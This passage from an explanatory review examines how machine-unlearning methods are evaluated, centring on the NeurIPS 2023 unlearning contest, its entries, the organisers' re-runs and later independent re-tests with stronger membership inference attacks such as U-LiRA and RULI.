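Reading a network's parameters would expose the filter, but Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can tell from the parameters alone whether the network has unlearned something.

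At each step of training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Two different batches can produce almost the same average. A company that wants to avoid the work of unlearning could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contains the woman's photograph with a batch that doesn't contain it but leads to nearly the same parameters. The new log would describe a plausible training run that never used her photograph and ended with the network the company already has. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

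If a network counts as unlearned whenever training on the retain set could have produced its parameters, then the company's unmodified network counts as unlearned. But that network was trained on her photograph, so the definition contradicts itself.

Forging gets easier as batches grow. The variance of a batch's average change is inversely proportional to the batch size, so large batches all produce similar steps and a substitute is easy to find. Thudi and colleagues experimented with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random substitute batches and kept the one whose step was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters differed from the originals by a distance of about one millionth. They forged a sample of individual steps, not a complete training run, and acknowledge that a stricter check of the log might detect their attack.

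They conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about its procedure. The procedure must ensure removal, and outsiders must be able to check that the company carried it out. Even a method with a mathematical guarantee needs this check, since the guarantee doesn't apply if the company ran a different method.

The contest met the demand for outside scrutiny because the organisers ran every entry. It also avoided the contradiction by fixing the training procedure and comparing many networks. A forger must choose batches selectively, which the fixed procedure does not allow. But the contest did not require entries to have properties that ensure removal, or entrants to explain why their code would remove anything. The score depended only on the outputs of the networks that the code produced.

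Scrutiny is harder to arrange when the woman deals directly with a company. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats this as a security problem and proposes a cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on a retrained reference generally cannot be audited, because the reference is unknown, and proposes a statistical criterion for outputs instead. The contest's organisers had retrained networks for comparison, but a company that unlearns to avoid retraining has none. A criterion for outputs is easier to test, though it cannot by itself rule out a filter.

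### Unlearning as a game

Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) make a different complaint about existing scores in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, first circulated in 2024 as *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. Many researchers report how well a membership inference attack does against the unlearned network. If the photographs in the forget set happen to be clearer than those in the test set, an attack based on confidence will partly succeed even against a retrained network, which was trained on neither set. Retraining may then get a worse score than an approximate method. This happened in one of the 2024 version's experiments, on networks trained with added privacy noise, where an approximate method scored 0.488 and retraining 0.479.

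To prevent this, Tu and colleagues define a game. The evaluator divides the data at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. A network trains on the first two and unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the network and a supply of examples that come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and must say which. His *advantage* is the difference between how often he answers "forget set" in the first case and in the second, averaged over all possible divisions of the data, with any minus sign removed. The quality of the method is

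Q = 1 − (the largest advantage of any efficient attacker).

Retraining gets a Q of exactly 1. Across all divisions, each photograph appears in the forget set as often as in the test set, so an attacker's bias towards clear photographs cancels out. Since nobody can go through all divisions, Tu and colleagues use two, the second being the first with its forget and test sets swapped, so that the bias still cancels out. It generally doesn't with two random divisions, and they prove that an attacker can then have an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

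They also require a method with a guaranteed ε to score well. They prove that the advantage is at most 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)). For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, this is about 0.49. With the same δ, the bound reaches 1 at ε = log 3, or about 1.1. No advantage can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information for larger values of ε. The 2024 version's experiments used values of 50 and above. Q fell as ε rose, as the researchers expected, but the bound does not explain this result because it places no limit on the advantage at those values.

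Tu and colleagues write that the contest's metric does not give retraining a perfect score, and they left it out of their experiments because it takes too long to compute. Their objection is only partly right. The contest compared networks on the same photograph, so differences between clear and blurred photographs caused no bias, and retraining would get an ε of 0 if the true error rates were used. Retraining can lose points because the contest chose the best cut among 512 values on each side. Suppose two of the three highest values come from the list with the higher median and one from the other list. A cut just below them gives an ε of log 2, or about 0.69, and the photograph loses half its point. This pattern occurs in about three out of eight cases even when both lists come from the same distribution, so retraining would not reliably get an F of 1.

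The contest meets the second requirement apart from such chance effects. By the data-processing argument, a method with a guaranteed ε below 0.5 has a true ε below 0.5 on every photograph. The contest falls short of the game because it uses one forget set for each ranking instead of averaging over many, and because it considers only a narrow family of attackers.

The practical version of the game has a similar weakness. Nobody can compute the largest advantage that any efficient attacker could have, so Tu and colleagues use known attacks that judge one example at a time from the network's outputs. In the 2024 version, retraining scored 0.993 with these attacks and the best approximate method scored 0.888. A network that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587, which the researchers attribute partly to the weakness of current attacks. The filter would pass the practical version because the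 attacker sees only the network's outputs, whereas in the full game the attacker receives the network itself and could find the list of photographs inside the filter.

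## The NeurIPS 2023 entries and the organisers' re-runs

*Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides about the contest by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, lists two outcomes the organisers had feared. One was that nobody would beat the baseline, a simple method that trains the original network a little longer on the retain set. The other was that an entrant would win by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, without unlearning anything. About 40% of the leaderboard scored above the baseline, so the first did not happen. The second is harder to rule out, because an entry that exploited a loophole would also get a high score.

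### Participation and rankings

Only about a quarter of the 5,161 people who registered submitted code. For 500 of those who submitted, including 44 in the top 100, it was their first competition. Triantafillou and colleagues count 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions at the close, though they write "nearly 1,200 teams" in their abstract. The top seven teams won prizes of $5,000 to $10,000, according to *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (toshi_k, 2024), a Japanese slide deck by a member of the fifth-placed team.

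The baseline was a single pass of training over the retain set, and toshi_k remembers it as hard to beat. Further passes lowered its score, so more training on the retain set did not simply bring the network closer to the retrained reference.

Even the leading entries had low scores in absolute terms. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, a web page by Ahn, Lee and colleagues of the eighth-placed team, Forget, reports a score of about 0.046 for the baseline and 0.1024 for the team's best submission. A method that put every photograph into the fourth bin and lost no accuracy would have scored 0.125, and in that bin an attacker who makes both kinds of error equally often is right at least 82% of the time. A photograph with an ε below 1 scores at least half a point. So unless lost accuracy reduced the team's score by more than a fifth, at most about a quarter of the photographs had an ε below 1, and an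 attacker could still recognise unlearning on most of them.

The organisers used a second forget set for the final ranking, which seems to have changed the order of the teams. The fifth-placed team scored 0.0785 on the private leaderboard. The eighth-placed team must have scored less there, so the averages of over 0.09 that Ahn and colleagues report evidently come from the public leaderboard. The two methods that the fifth-placed team later combined had scored only about 0.072 and 0.071 on the public leaderboard. Combining them may explain part of the team's rise, but the choice of people to forget probably mattered too.

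Chance also affected the scores. The fifth-placed team submitted two versions that differed only in which method produced 20 of the 512 networks, and they scored 0.0785 and 0.0756. Ahn and colleagues report a spread of ±0.0065 for one of their algorithms. They chose one loss function over another because it raised the score from 0.0653 to 0.0680, a gain smaller than that spread. Teams may therefore have based some of their fine adjustments during the contest on random variation in the scores.

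### Erasing and repairing

Most of the leading entries first damaged the network to erase the influence of the forget set, and then repaired its accuracy, mainly by training it on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues call these phases "erase" and "repair", but warn that the division is not strict, because a network that trains only on the retain set also loses some of what it had learned from other examples.

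The winning team, Fanchuan, submitted an unlearning method that had two steps. The first made one pass over the forget set, pushing the network's prediction for each photograph towards equal confidence in all ten age groups. The second ran for eight rounds. Each round pushed the network's outputs for forget-set photographs away from its outputs for randomly chosen retain-set photographs, then trained the network on the retain set for one pass. The team fitted eight rounds into the time limit instead of six by processing more photographs at a time.

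The retrained reference would rarely give all ten age groups equal probability, so Fanchuan's method overshoots on purpose and relies on the repair passes to return the network's confidence to an ordinary level. Entrants could not compare their networks with the organisers' retrained ones, so the team could judge only from its leaderboard score whether the repair had stopped in the right place.

The second-placed team, from Kookmin University in South Korea, used gradients to choose which weights to erase. A gradient indicates how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in a weight would change the network's error. For each weight, the team computed one gradient on the forget set and another on an equally large random sample of the retain set, then subtracted one from the other. The team reasoned that if the two gradients are similar, training on the retain set will keep moving the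 weight back towards the value the forget set had given it. The code therefore replaced the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest differences with new random values. It then trained the network on the retain set for five passes, using a learning rate for the old weights that was a tenth of the rate for the new ones.

The difference is also small when both of a weight's gradients are close to zero, which is probably true of many weights in a network that classifies 99% of its training images correctly. Some of the 30% may therefore have mattered little for either set. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), also at Kookmin University, returned to the idea in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*.

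Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to the convolutional weights, without selecting among them. His code then trained the network on the retain set for four passes, adding much less noise before the last. During this training, photographs from the most common age group counted with a weight of 1 and all others with a weight of 0.05, so groups of images with many faces of that age changed the network more. Nearly the whole forget set belonged to the same age group, so the weighting concentrated the training on the kind of face for which the contest measured forgetting.

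Sebastian Oleszko, in fourth place, erased the most. He kept only the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, gave the rest new starting values, and trained the network for 3.2 passes over the retain set, compared with 30 passes in the original training. He also trained it to spread its confidence about as evenly as the original network did on each retain-set photograph. Otherwise, after so little training, the network might be much more or less confident than a fully trained one, and the contest's attacks would detect the difference.

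The other three entries that the organisers later re-ran combined similar elements. The sixth-placed team, Algorithmic Amnesiacs, reset the first and last layers. In its trials on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, these layers differed most between networks trained with and without the forget set. Jiaxi Sun, in seventh place, reset the last layer and added noise to nine layers chosen at random. Forget, the eighth-placed team, reset a few random layers, trained the network to reproduce the original network's outputs on slightly noisy retain-set images, and repeated both steps three or four times.

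Resetting a weight destroys what the woman's photograph contributed to it, so Oleszko's method has a better claim to removing her photograph's influence than Fanchuan's. But the surviving 1% of weights still came from training that included her photograph. Several entries, most heavily Amnesiacs and Forget, also use the original network as a teacher during repair. That network was trained on her photograph, so its outputs for other faces may pass on some of the photograph's influence. A high score does not show how much influence returned this way.

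### Variety across the 512 runs

Ahn and colleagues describe how the scoring shaped their design. They first tried choosing layers by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's output depends on each parameter. This scored 0.0486, slightly below the 0.0496 from further training alone, while choosing layers at random scored 0.0617. They attribute this to Fisher information selecting the same layers in every run, which makes the 512 networks too similar. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the contest's setup, in which every run started from the same network and any variety had to come from the entry's own code.

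The fifth-placed team, toshi_k and marvelworld, varied its networks by using two methods in one submission. The better of its two final versions produced 246 of the 512 networks with one method and 266 with the other. According to toshi_k, this scored higher than attempts to merge the two methods into one.

A mixture of two unlearning methods can do better than either method alone. Suppose half of the retrained networks give the woman's photograph a scaled confidence near 1 and the other half a value near 3. One method always produces 1 and another always produces 3. An attacker who knows that a company used the first method can be sure that a network with a value of 3 was retrained. But if the company tosses a coin to choose between the methods, its networks follow the same distribution as the retrained ones. The contest's definition allows this, since an unlearning method may be random.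 The benefit of mixing would disappear if an attacker could recognise from the parameters which method the company had used and apply the cut that suits it, but the contest's attacks never looked at the parameters.

One of the team's two methods also came close to imitating a retrained network directly. Marvelworld identified forget-set photographs that a network trained from scratch would probably misclassify with high confidence, gave them those wrong labels, and trained the network on them together with the retain set. According to the slides, the aim was to reproduce the errors a retrained network would make. This changes the network's answers to the woman's photograph in the direction the contest measured, but no part of the step is designed to remove what the network learned from it. The method resembles the filter that returns plausible confidences, except that it changes the weights.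 The organisers could not reproduce the entry and left it out of their later study.

In his slides, which Triantafillou and colleagues reproduce in their own, Achour argues that the retrained network is not always the ideal result, and that similarity to it is a rather poor measure of unlearning performance. The retrained network is still the natural standard for the woman's request. Achour's second point is stronger if it is about the contest's particular measure of similarity, which used one output for each photograph.

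### How the organisers repeated the measurement

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues re-ran seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth. They drew a new forget set and compared the entries with the baseline and five published methods. In most experiments they used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained networks for each estimate of F, twice as many as in the contest, and repeated the estimate up to 20 times to get a margin of error.

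The organisers also varied how much computation the repetitions shared. The full version, which follows the definition most closely, trains 1,024 new original networks and 1,024 new retrained ones for every repetition, and applies the unlearning method to each of the originals. The partly reused version trains both groups once and repeats only the unlearning. The version that needs the least compute starts every unlearning run from the same original network. The contest had used this version, with 512 networks and no repetition. A fourth version, bootstrapping, trains a pool of networks and draws random samples from it, so the same network can appear several times.

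The numbers below follow from these designs, for 20 repetitions with 1,024 networks of each kind.

| Version | Original networks to train | Retrained networks to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 40,960 |
| Bootstrapping from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Partly reused | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Single original network | 1 | 1,024 | 1,025 |

All the versions except the single-network one gave similar values of F and ranked the methods in the same order. The partly reused version nearly matched the full one's results with a twentieth of the training. Bootstrapping worked less well with smaller pools, and drawing more samples from the same pool did not help.

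Fanchuan got a lower F under the single-network version than under the others. Its method is the most deterministic of the seven, because it adds no noise and resets no weights. The organisers suggest that 1,024 runs of such a method from one starting network may not cover the whole range of retrained networks, especially if the starting network is unusual. Fanchuan won the contest despite this. Other entrants with deterministic methods may have had the same problem and been overlooked, since the organisers re-ran only entries that had done well under the single-network version, which takes less compute.

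The organisers also checked whether their attacks had overfitted. The attacker chose the best cut on 1,024 networks of each kind and measured its error rates on another 1,024. The cut sometimes made no errors of one kind on the new networks, a result the contest's rules would have discarded, so the organisers smoothed the distributions before measuring. F rose slightly for the entries, as expected if the original attacks had overfitted, but their ranking did not change. Using more networks to measure the errors lowered F slightly, within the margin of error.

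These checks show that the score is repeatable. The organisers varied the number of networks and how the attacker chose cut-offs, but the attacker still saw only a network's confidence on unaltered photographs from the forget set. A method that merely imitated the right confidence would have kept its place in the ranking each time. The margins of error cover only the randomness of training and unlearning for one forget set, not how the ranking would change if other people asked for deletion.

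### Forgetting and accuracy

Oleszko's method had the highest F in the re-runs, and Forget's was also near the top. In the contest they had finished fourth and eighth, behind Fanchuan, Kookmin and Achour. Some of the difference comes from utility, which the final score includes and F does not. Oleszko's entry lost more of its score to the utility adjustment than any other, which the organisers consider unsurprising for a method that discards 99% of the weights. The new forget set, the larger number of networks and the variety of starting networks may also have contributed.

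The methods lost accuracy on different data. Networks from Kookmin and Achour stayed accurate on the retain set but did worse on the test set of new faces, while those from Forget were less accurate on the retain set than on the test set. SCRUB, one of the published methods, kept both accuracies high and had a low F. The final score combines these results into one number, although a company that mainly serves new users would care more about accuracy on the test set than on the retain set.

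The organisers tested whether phases could be exchanged between methods by replacing the repair phases of Kookmin and Fanchuan with Achour's weighted training. They adjusted the learning rates to keep the average step size the same. Kookmin's score improved slightly, while Fanchuan's fell and became more variable. Fanchuan alternates between erasing and repairing, and the organisers suspect that uneven steps make this alternation unstable. Achour's own method scored slightly lower with ordinary training, but the difference was within the margin of error, so his weighting was not the main reason for his result.

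### Other ways to measure forgetting

Many earlier papers reported the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the unlearned and retrained networks' accuracy on the forget set. The baseline's networks classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, 8 percentage points more than the retrained ones. The baseline also had the lowest F, so both measures indicated a problem with it. But the two measures gave conflicting results for several other methods, and the organisers conclude that the gap is a poor substitute for their measure.

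An unlearned network can have the same accuracy as the retrained networks and still be easy to tell apart from them. It can make as many mistakes but on different photographs, or give the same answers with a different degree of confidence. If retrained networks are typically 90% sure of the woman's age group and unlearned ones 99.9% sure, both are right, but their scaled confidences are about 2.2 and 6.9. The contest's attacks can detect both kinds of difference, but the accuracy gap doesn't show either.

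The organisers also tried a simple membership inference attack that works with a single network. It records the network's error on each photograph in the forget set and the test set, and uses those errors to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier could succeed just because one set is harder than the other, so the organisers ran the attack on 500 unlearned and 500 retrained networks and used the difference in its success rate.

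The entries also appeared to do better than the baseline on this test, but their order was different, and Oleszko's method, which was clearly ahead in F, did not stand out. The margins of error were so wide that the organisers drew no firm conclusion about the ranking. The ranking was stable across attacks from the contest's own family, but the organisers could not confirm it with this one, the only membership attack in the study from outside that family.

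### Which photographs stayed exposed

In the re-runs, the methods also differed in how well they forgot individual photographs. The baseline left several photographs near the highest measurable ε. Forget, the eighth-placed entry, left very few above 4, a level at which an attacker with equal false-positive and false-negative rates is right about 98% of the time. The other leading entries left more photographs above that level. For someone who wants protection against the worst outcome, Forget may have been one of the best entries in the contest.

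Apart from the photographs that every method left exposed, the methods often failed on different people. Some photographs were hard for both Oleszko's and Kookmin's methods. The hardest photographs for Oleszko's and Forget's methods overlapped much less, although both methods had a high F. Three published methods, L1 Sparse, SalUn and Random Label, each left badly exposed a group of photographs that Oleszko's method handled better. Whether the woman's photograph was well protected could therefore depend on which of two similarly ranked methods the company used.

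A company could in principle measure ε for the people who had asked for deletion and choose a method accordingly, but the partly reused version of the test requires about 2,000 training runs, and approximate unlearning is meant to avoid even one. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that one could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on the result for later requests, but only with strong evidence that its performance does not change unexpectedly between forget sets or datasets.

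### From faces to handwriting

To test how well the methods transfer, the organisers used FEMNIST, a collection of digits and letters handwritten by many people. The network has to recognise which of 62 characters an image shows. The organisers reduced the collection to 30,400 images, the size of the face dataset, and again kept each person's images on the same side of the split. The forget set had 467 images and the retain set 23,853. These similarities to the face dataset made it more likely that settings from the contest would still work.

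The organisers first ran the methods with the settings they had used for faces, and then tried three values for each of three settings. Oleszko's method was by far the best with the original settings. After this light tuning, some of the entries did better than the published methods, but others didn't. Random Label, a simple published method that trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set and then repairs it on the retain set, overtook some of the contest's leaders.

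The organisers could not get Fanchuan's winning method to work well on FEMNIST, although they tried different learning rates for its two erasing steps and its repair step. Achour's weighting assumed ten classes and the age distribution of the face dataset, so the organisers had to replace it with ordinary training. They caution that poor results after so little tuning do not prove a method cannot work on FEMNIST, and that more tuning might change the ranking. That is fair, but a company with a new dataset would face the same difficulty, without 512 retrained networks and a leaderboard for checking which settings work. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, also found the contest's best method less reliable on other datasets and network types.

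### The comparison with published methods

On the face data, several entries beat all the published methods on both F and the final score. The organisers see this as substantial progress under their definition, but concede that the inventors of the published methods may have had other purposes, whereas entrants worked towards this score. Oleszko, for example, tuned his settings on the scores of his public submissions, and in his slides he calls such tuning very important for a high score.

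To compensate, the organisers tuned the published methods generously. For four of the five, they tried three values for each of three settings. They applied each configuration to 512 networks, repeated this ten times, and kept the configuration with the highest average final score. All 27 combinations come to 138,240 unlearning runs for one method. The organisers thus chose the published methods' settings using the same score that would later rank them, which would hardly be feasible in practice. They also gave Random Label a repair phase like those of the leading entries.

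This answers the objection that the published methods lost because their settings were badly chosen. The new forget set also helps, because the entries had to succeed again on people they had not been tuned for. But tuning three hyperparameters does not change a method's design. Entrants could add noise, combine methods, or take any other step that raised the score, while the published methods kept designs meant for other goals. SCRUB's high accuracy and low F may reflect a different priority as much as a weaker method.

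A fair comparison of the two groups would need a test that nobody had designed or tuned a method for. The simple membership attack comes closest, but the organisers report its results only for the entries and the baseline.

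## Independent re-tests of image unlearning with stronger membership attacks

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tested image unlearning methods, mostly published ones, with stronger membership attacks than the simple one the organisers had tried. Cadet and colleagues tested seven of the contest's entries, under new names.

### One rule for each photograph

Many tests of unlearning apply one rule to every example. An attacker might call a photograph "unlearned", rather than never seen, if the network's scaled confidence in the correct age group is above 5. But a network that never saw either picture may give 6 to a clear picture of a typical face and 2 to the woman's blurred one. If her picture gets 3.5 after the company's unlearning, the rule misses it, although 3.5 is suspiciously high for that picture.

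U-LiRA, the unlearning version of the likelihood ratio attack, makes a separate rule for each photograph. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, described it in March 2024, building on similar adaptations by others. U-LiRA adds one step to LiRA. After training shadow models on random samples that include the woman's photograph, the attacker applies the company's unlearning method to each of them, with the company's settings, to remove it. He then compares them with shadow models that never had the photograph, again fitting a bell curve N to each group's scaled confidence, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² for the networks that unlearned it and μ₀ and σ₀² for the others. If the company's network gives the value o, the probability that it once trained on her photograph is

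p = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²)],

and he answers "yes" if p is above one half. Suppose the curves have means of 4 and 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1. The woman's value of 3.5 then gives a p of about 0.73.

The contest's procedure closely resembles U-LiRA, since both compare scaled confidences photograph by photograph. But the contest used one starting network and one forget set for each ranking, while U-LiRA varies both, along with the training data. U-LiRA is also tested on networks that were not used to fit its curves, so fitting chance patterns cannot inflate its accuracy, as it could for the contest's attacks.

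The contest's attacks had one advantage over U-LiRA, which fits a bell curve and so describes some distributions badly. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the unlearned networks' values form two separate humps. U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time, while a version that fits a flexible curve reached nearly 80%. The contest's double threshold can pick out the gap between two humps. This matters for entries like the fifth-placed one, which mixed two methods and could have produced such a distribution.

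U-LiRA's results are usually given as the share of correct guesses, which can be used to calculate a lower bound on ε. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that if a method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning, even the best attacker cannot be right more often than e^ε/2 + δ, which is 82% for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. When δ = 0, the contest's two inequalities together give a tighter limit of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 62% for the same ε. By this limit, if an attack correctly tells unlearned from retrained networks 65% of the time, ε must be at least log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62.

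### Weak and strong attacks on published methods

Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou helped to write the U-LiRA paper and had also helped to organise the contest, so the paper is not an outside check on it. The paper also did not attack any contest entries. Hayes and colleagues tested seven published methods or simple baselines on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and had each network separately unlearn 40 forget sets of 200 images from a single class. This gave 10,240 unlearned networks for each method, half of which served as shadow models and half as targets.

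U-LiRA was compared with the strongest of several attacks that use one rule for all images. Before unlearning, both attacks were right over 78% of the time. The two unlearning methods that did best were SCRUB and one that favours sparse networks. After unlearning with either, the weaker attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's lead over random guessing was two to three times as large. If the weaker attack was right 55% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right about 60 to 65% of the time.

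However, the two attacks rank the methods similarly. Hayes and colleagues conclude that an attack that needs little compute may be good enough to show which of two methods is better, but not how much either protects anyone. This gives some support to the contest's ranking, since it suggests that a ranking can stay much the same under a different attack even when the measured leakage changes.

Protection also varied greatly between images. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, the researchers averaged p over 100 networks that had unlearned it. Every method left a noticeable number of images easier to recognise than before. Chance also affected how well a single image was protected. For one image, the researchers made 100 networks that differed only in the order of the training images. The image's average p was above 0.9, but U-LiRA wrongly concluded that ten of the networks had never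 trained on it. A company releases only one network, and an average over 512 runs can't show how well that network protects the woman.

Hayes and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to methods applying the same number of steps to every example, though some need more unlearning than others. When they made a language model unlearn random strings, the strings were hardest to recognise after two passes. Further passes raised the model's error on them to abnormal levels, which made them easier to recognise again. The researchers then stopped unlearning each string once the model's error on it matched that of models never trained on it. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%, because unlearning the remaining strings also affected those they had stopped unlearning.

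Hayes and colleagues write that many of the contest's top entries were variations of two methods they describe, CF-k and EU-k, but this similarity was a poor guide to how the leading entries performed. CF-k trains only the last layers of the network on the retain set, and EU-k first resets those layers. CF-k did little for most images in the forget set in their experiment, but the leading entries changed far more of the network than its last layers.

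### Seven entries under new names

Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods: three simple baselines, eight published methods and the contest's top seven entries. They left out the eighth-placed entry, Forget, which had done well in the organisers' re-runs. They named the entries after their techniques, and the paper lists each one's place in the contest.

The list includes the fifth-placed entry, which the organisers could not reproduce. Cadet and colleagues call it Convolution-Transpose and describe it as swapping rows and columns in the weights of the convolutional layers, then training on the retain set. This is at most part of what the team, marvelworld, submitted, because it omits the wrong labels the team gave to some photographs and its mixture of two methods across the 512 runs. The benchmark therefore measures how well a simplified version works but does not explain why the submitted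 entry scored as it did.

The tests used five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, the related 100-class CIFAR-100, and UTKFace (faces, sorted here into five age groups). Cadet and colleagues used ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on all but the faces, for nine combinations of dataset and network. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images, compared with about 2% in the contest. For each method and combination, they tried 300 settings and then ran unlearning on ten networks that had started from different random values.

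They chose the settings by comparing accuracy with that of a retrained network and by running a simple membership attack. The contest limited methods to about 20% of retraining time, but the benchmark had no equivalent limit. On MNIST with ResNet-18, the winning method took nearly half as long as retraining.

For the main ranking, Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods in each combination into three groups, by how closely their accuracy matched the retrained network's and by how poorly the simple attack performed. The table shows in how many of the nine combinations each method was in the best group. The last column shows how often any method that beat it on one measure did worse on the other.

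| Contest place and team | Name in the benchmark | Accuracy: best group | Simple attack: best group | Unbeaten on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Fanchuan | Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2, Kookmin | Masked-Small-Gradients | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, Achour | Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 4, Oleszko | Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 5, toshi_k and marvelworld | Convolution-Transpose | 7 | 9 | 3 |
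| 6, Algorithmic Amnesiacs | Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 7, Jiaxi Sun | Repeated-Noise-Injection | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| none | Fine-tuning on the retain set | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The re-tests support Kookmin's second place but not Fanchuan's first. Against the simple attack, Fanchuan's method was in the best group less often than any other entry or plain fine-tuning. The simplified fifth-placed method tied for first on this measure. CF-k was in the best group against the simple attack only once, and EU-k failed to produce usable networks in four combinations, so their weaknesses are poor evidence about the entries that Hayes and colleagues compared with them.

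The face dataset is the closest match to the contest's task. On it, the retrained ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of the retain set and 76% of the test images, to the nearest per cent. Achour's method matched both figures. Fanchuan's reached 90% and 70%, the worst result of the seven entries. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, however, Fanchuan's method came closest of all 18 to the retrained network's accuracy, while Kookmin's classified only 38% of the test images correctly, against 55% for the retrained network. A company choosing between the methods could not learn from either this ranking or the contest's how they would behave on its own data.

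Results also depended on the type of network. Against the simple attack, the entries from Achour and Sun were in the best group on all five datasets with ResNet-18, but on only two of four with TinyViT. Kookmin's method and Convolution-Transpose were in the best group on every dataset with both networks. Both methods were designed for convolutional layers, but Cadet and colleagues explain that they still work on TinyViT because it contains some convolutions.

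The last column of the table shows that in every combination, some other method did at least as well as Kookmin's on both measures and better on one. This does not support Cadet and colleagues' conclusion that Kookmin's method consistently outperforms the others. The method is still reliably good, which is useful to a company that cannot test many alternatives.

### What the simple attack missed

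Fine-tuning did well in this benchmark, although one pass of training on the retain set had the lowest forgetting score in the contest's re-runs. Careful tuning and the weaker test each explain some of the difference. The test is a simple attack that applies the same rule to every image, based on the network's error on that image. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it was right 73% of the time against the original network but only 50% of the time after fine-tuning, about the same as after retraining. Its accuracy was close to 50% for most methods, so it barely separated good methods from mediocre ones.

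It also made a kind of mistake that U-LiRA is designed to avoid. On CIFAR-100 it labelled 10% of the forget-set images as training data for all ten retrained ResNet-18 networks, although none of the networks had seen them. Random guessing would do this for only about one image in a thousand, so the result reflects the images themselves, which are probably easy to classify.

Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA against the best methods from the first round. They used only CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, trained 64 networks on different splits of the data, and divided each network's training images into forget and retain sets in ten different ways, which gave 640 unlearned networks for each method. They conclude that Kookmin's method and Convolution-Transpose resist the attack, but don't say this of any other entry. Their list of top performers includes the entries placed second to sixth but not the winner.

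This is the best outside evidence that a highly ranked entry did more than withstand the organisers' own attacks. However, it covers only one dataset of small images and one type of network, and it uses settings tuned for the benchmark instead of the teams' submitted settings. The researchers also averaged the results over randomly chosen images, which can hide a few that are highly vulnerable to attack.

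### Harder images to forget

Both 2024 studies drew their forget sets at random, either from one class or from the whole training set. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (USENIX Security 2025) tested forget sets in which some images are hard to forget. Its researchers first ran LiRA on ordinary trained networks to find images the networks had memorised strongly ("vulnerable") and images they had hardly memorised ("protected"). They then put 600 of each into one forget set and attacked only the vulnerable ones.

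They also developed an attack called RULI, and tested both RULI and U-LiRA on each kind of forget set. The table gives their results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the share of unlearned images that the attacker recognises when false alarms are limited to 1% of the images the network never saw. Guessing would achieve 1%.

| Attack | Images under attack | Correct guesses | Recognised at 1% false alarms |
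|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 53.32% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable, among protected ones | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable, among protected ones | 65.5% | 11.8% |

The choice of images made far more difference than the choice of attack. With δ = 0, the contest's formula converts a recognition rate of 11.8% at a 1% false alarm rate to an ε of about 2.5, which scores 0.0625 points. The U-LiRA figures come from the researchers' own implementation, not the original code.

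Vulnerable images were often harder to unlearn together with protected ones. In a single run, RULI's accuracy was 54.5% when SCRUB unlearned only vulnerable images and 68.3% when it unlearned both kinds together. The researchers suspect that the method averages its changes over a batch, so images that need little unlearning dilute the effect on those that need a lot. If so, a person's protection depends partly on who else requests deletion around the same time.

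The contest's forget sets were mixed in this sense. The organisers drew them without regard to memorisation, and some photographs stayed badly exposed under all twelve methods in the re-runs. But the contest used only two forget sets and the re-runs on faces used one, and F averaged over whatever mixture each contained. A forget set with more unusual faces would probably have lowered most scores, but it might not have changed their order much. When *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* moved from random images to the mixed set, recognition at 1% false alarms rose for all four methods it tested, from 1–7% to 1.9–22.75%, and the methods kept the same order. These were single runs of published methods, so they only weakly support the contest's ranking, but they are a strong reason not to read F as a level of protection.

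### Privacy and resemblance to retraining

RULI also separates two comparisons that are easy to confuse. An attacker who wants to know whether the company ever used the woman's photograph must tell a network that unlearned it from one that never had it but unlearned other people's photographs. The contest instead compared networks that had unlearned her photograph with networks retrained from scratch.

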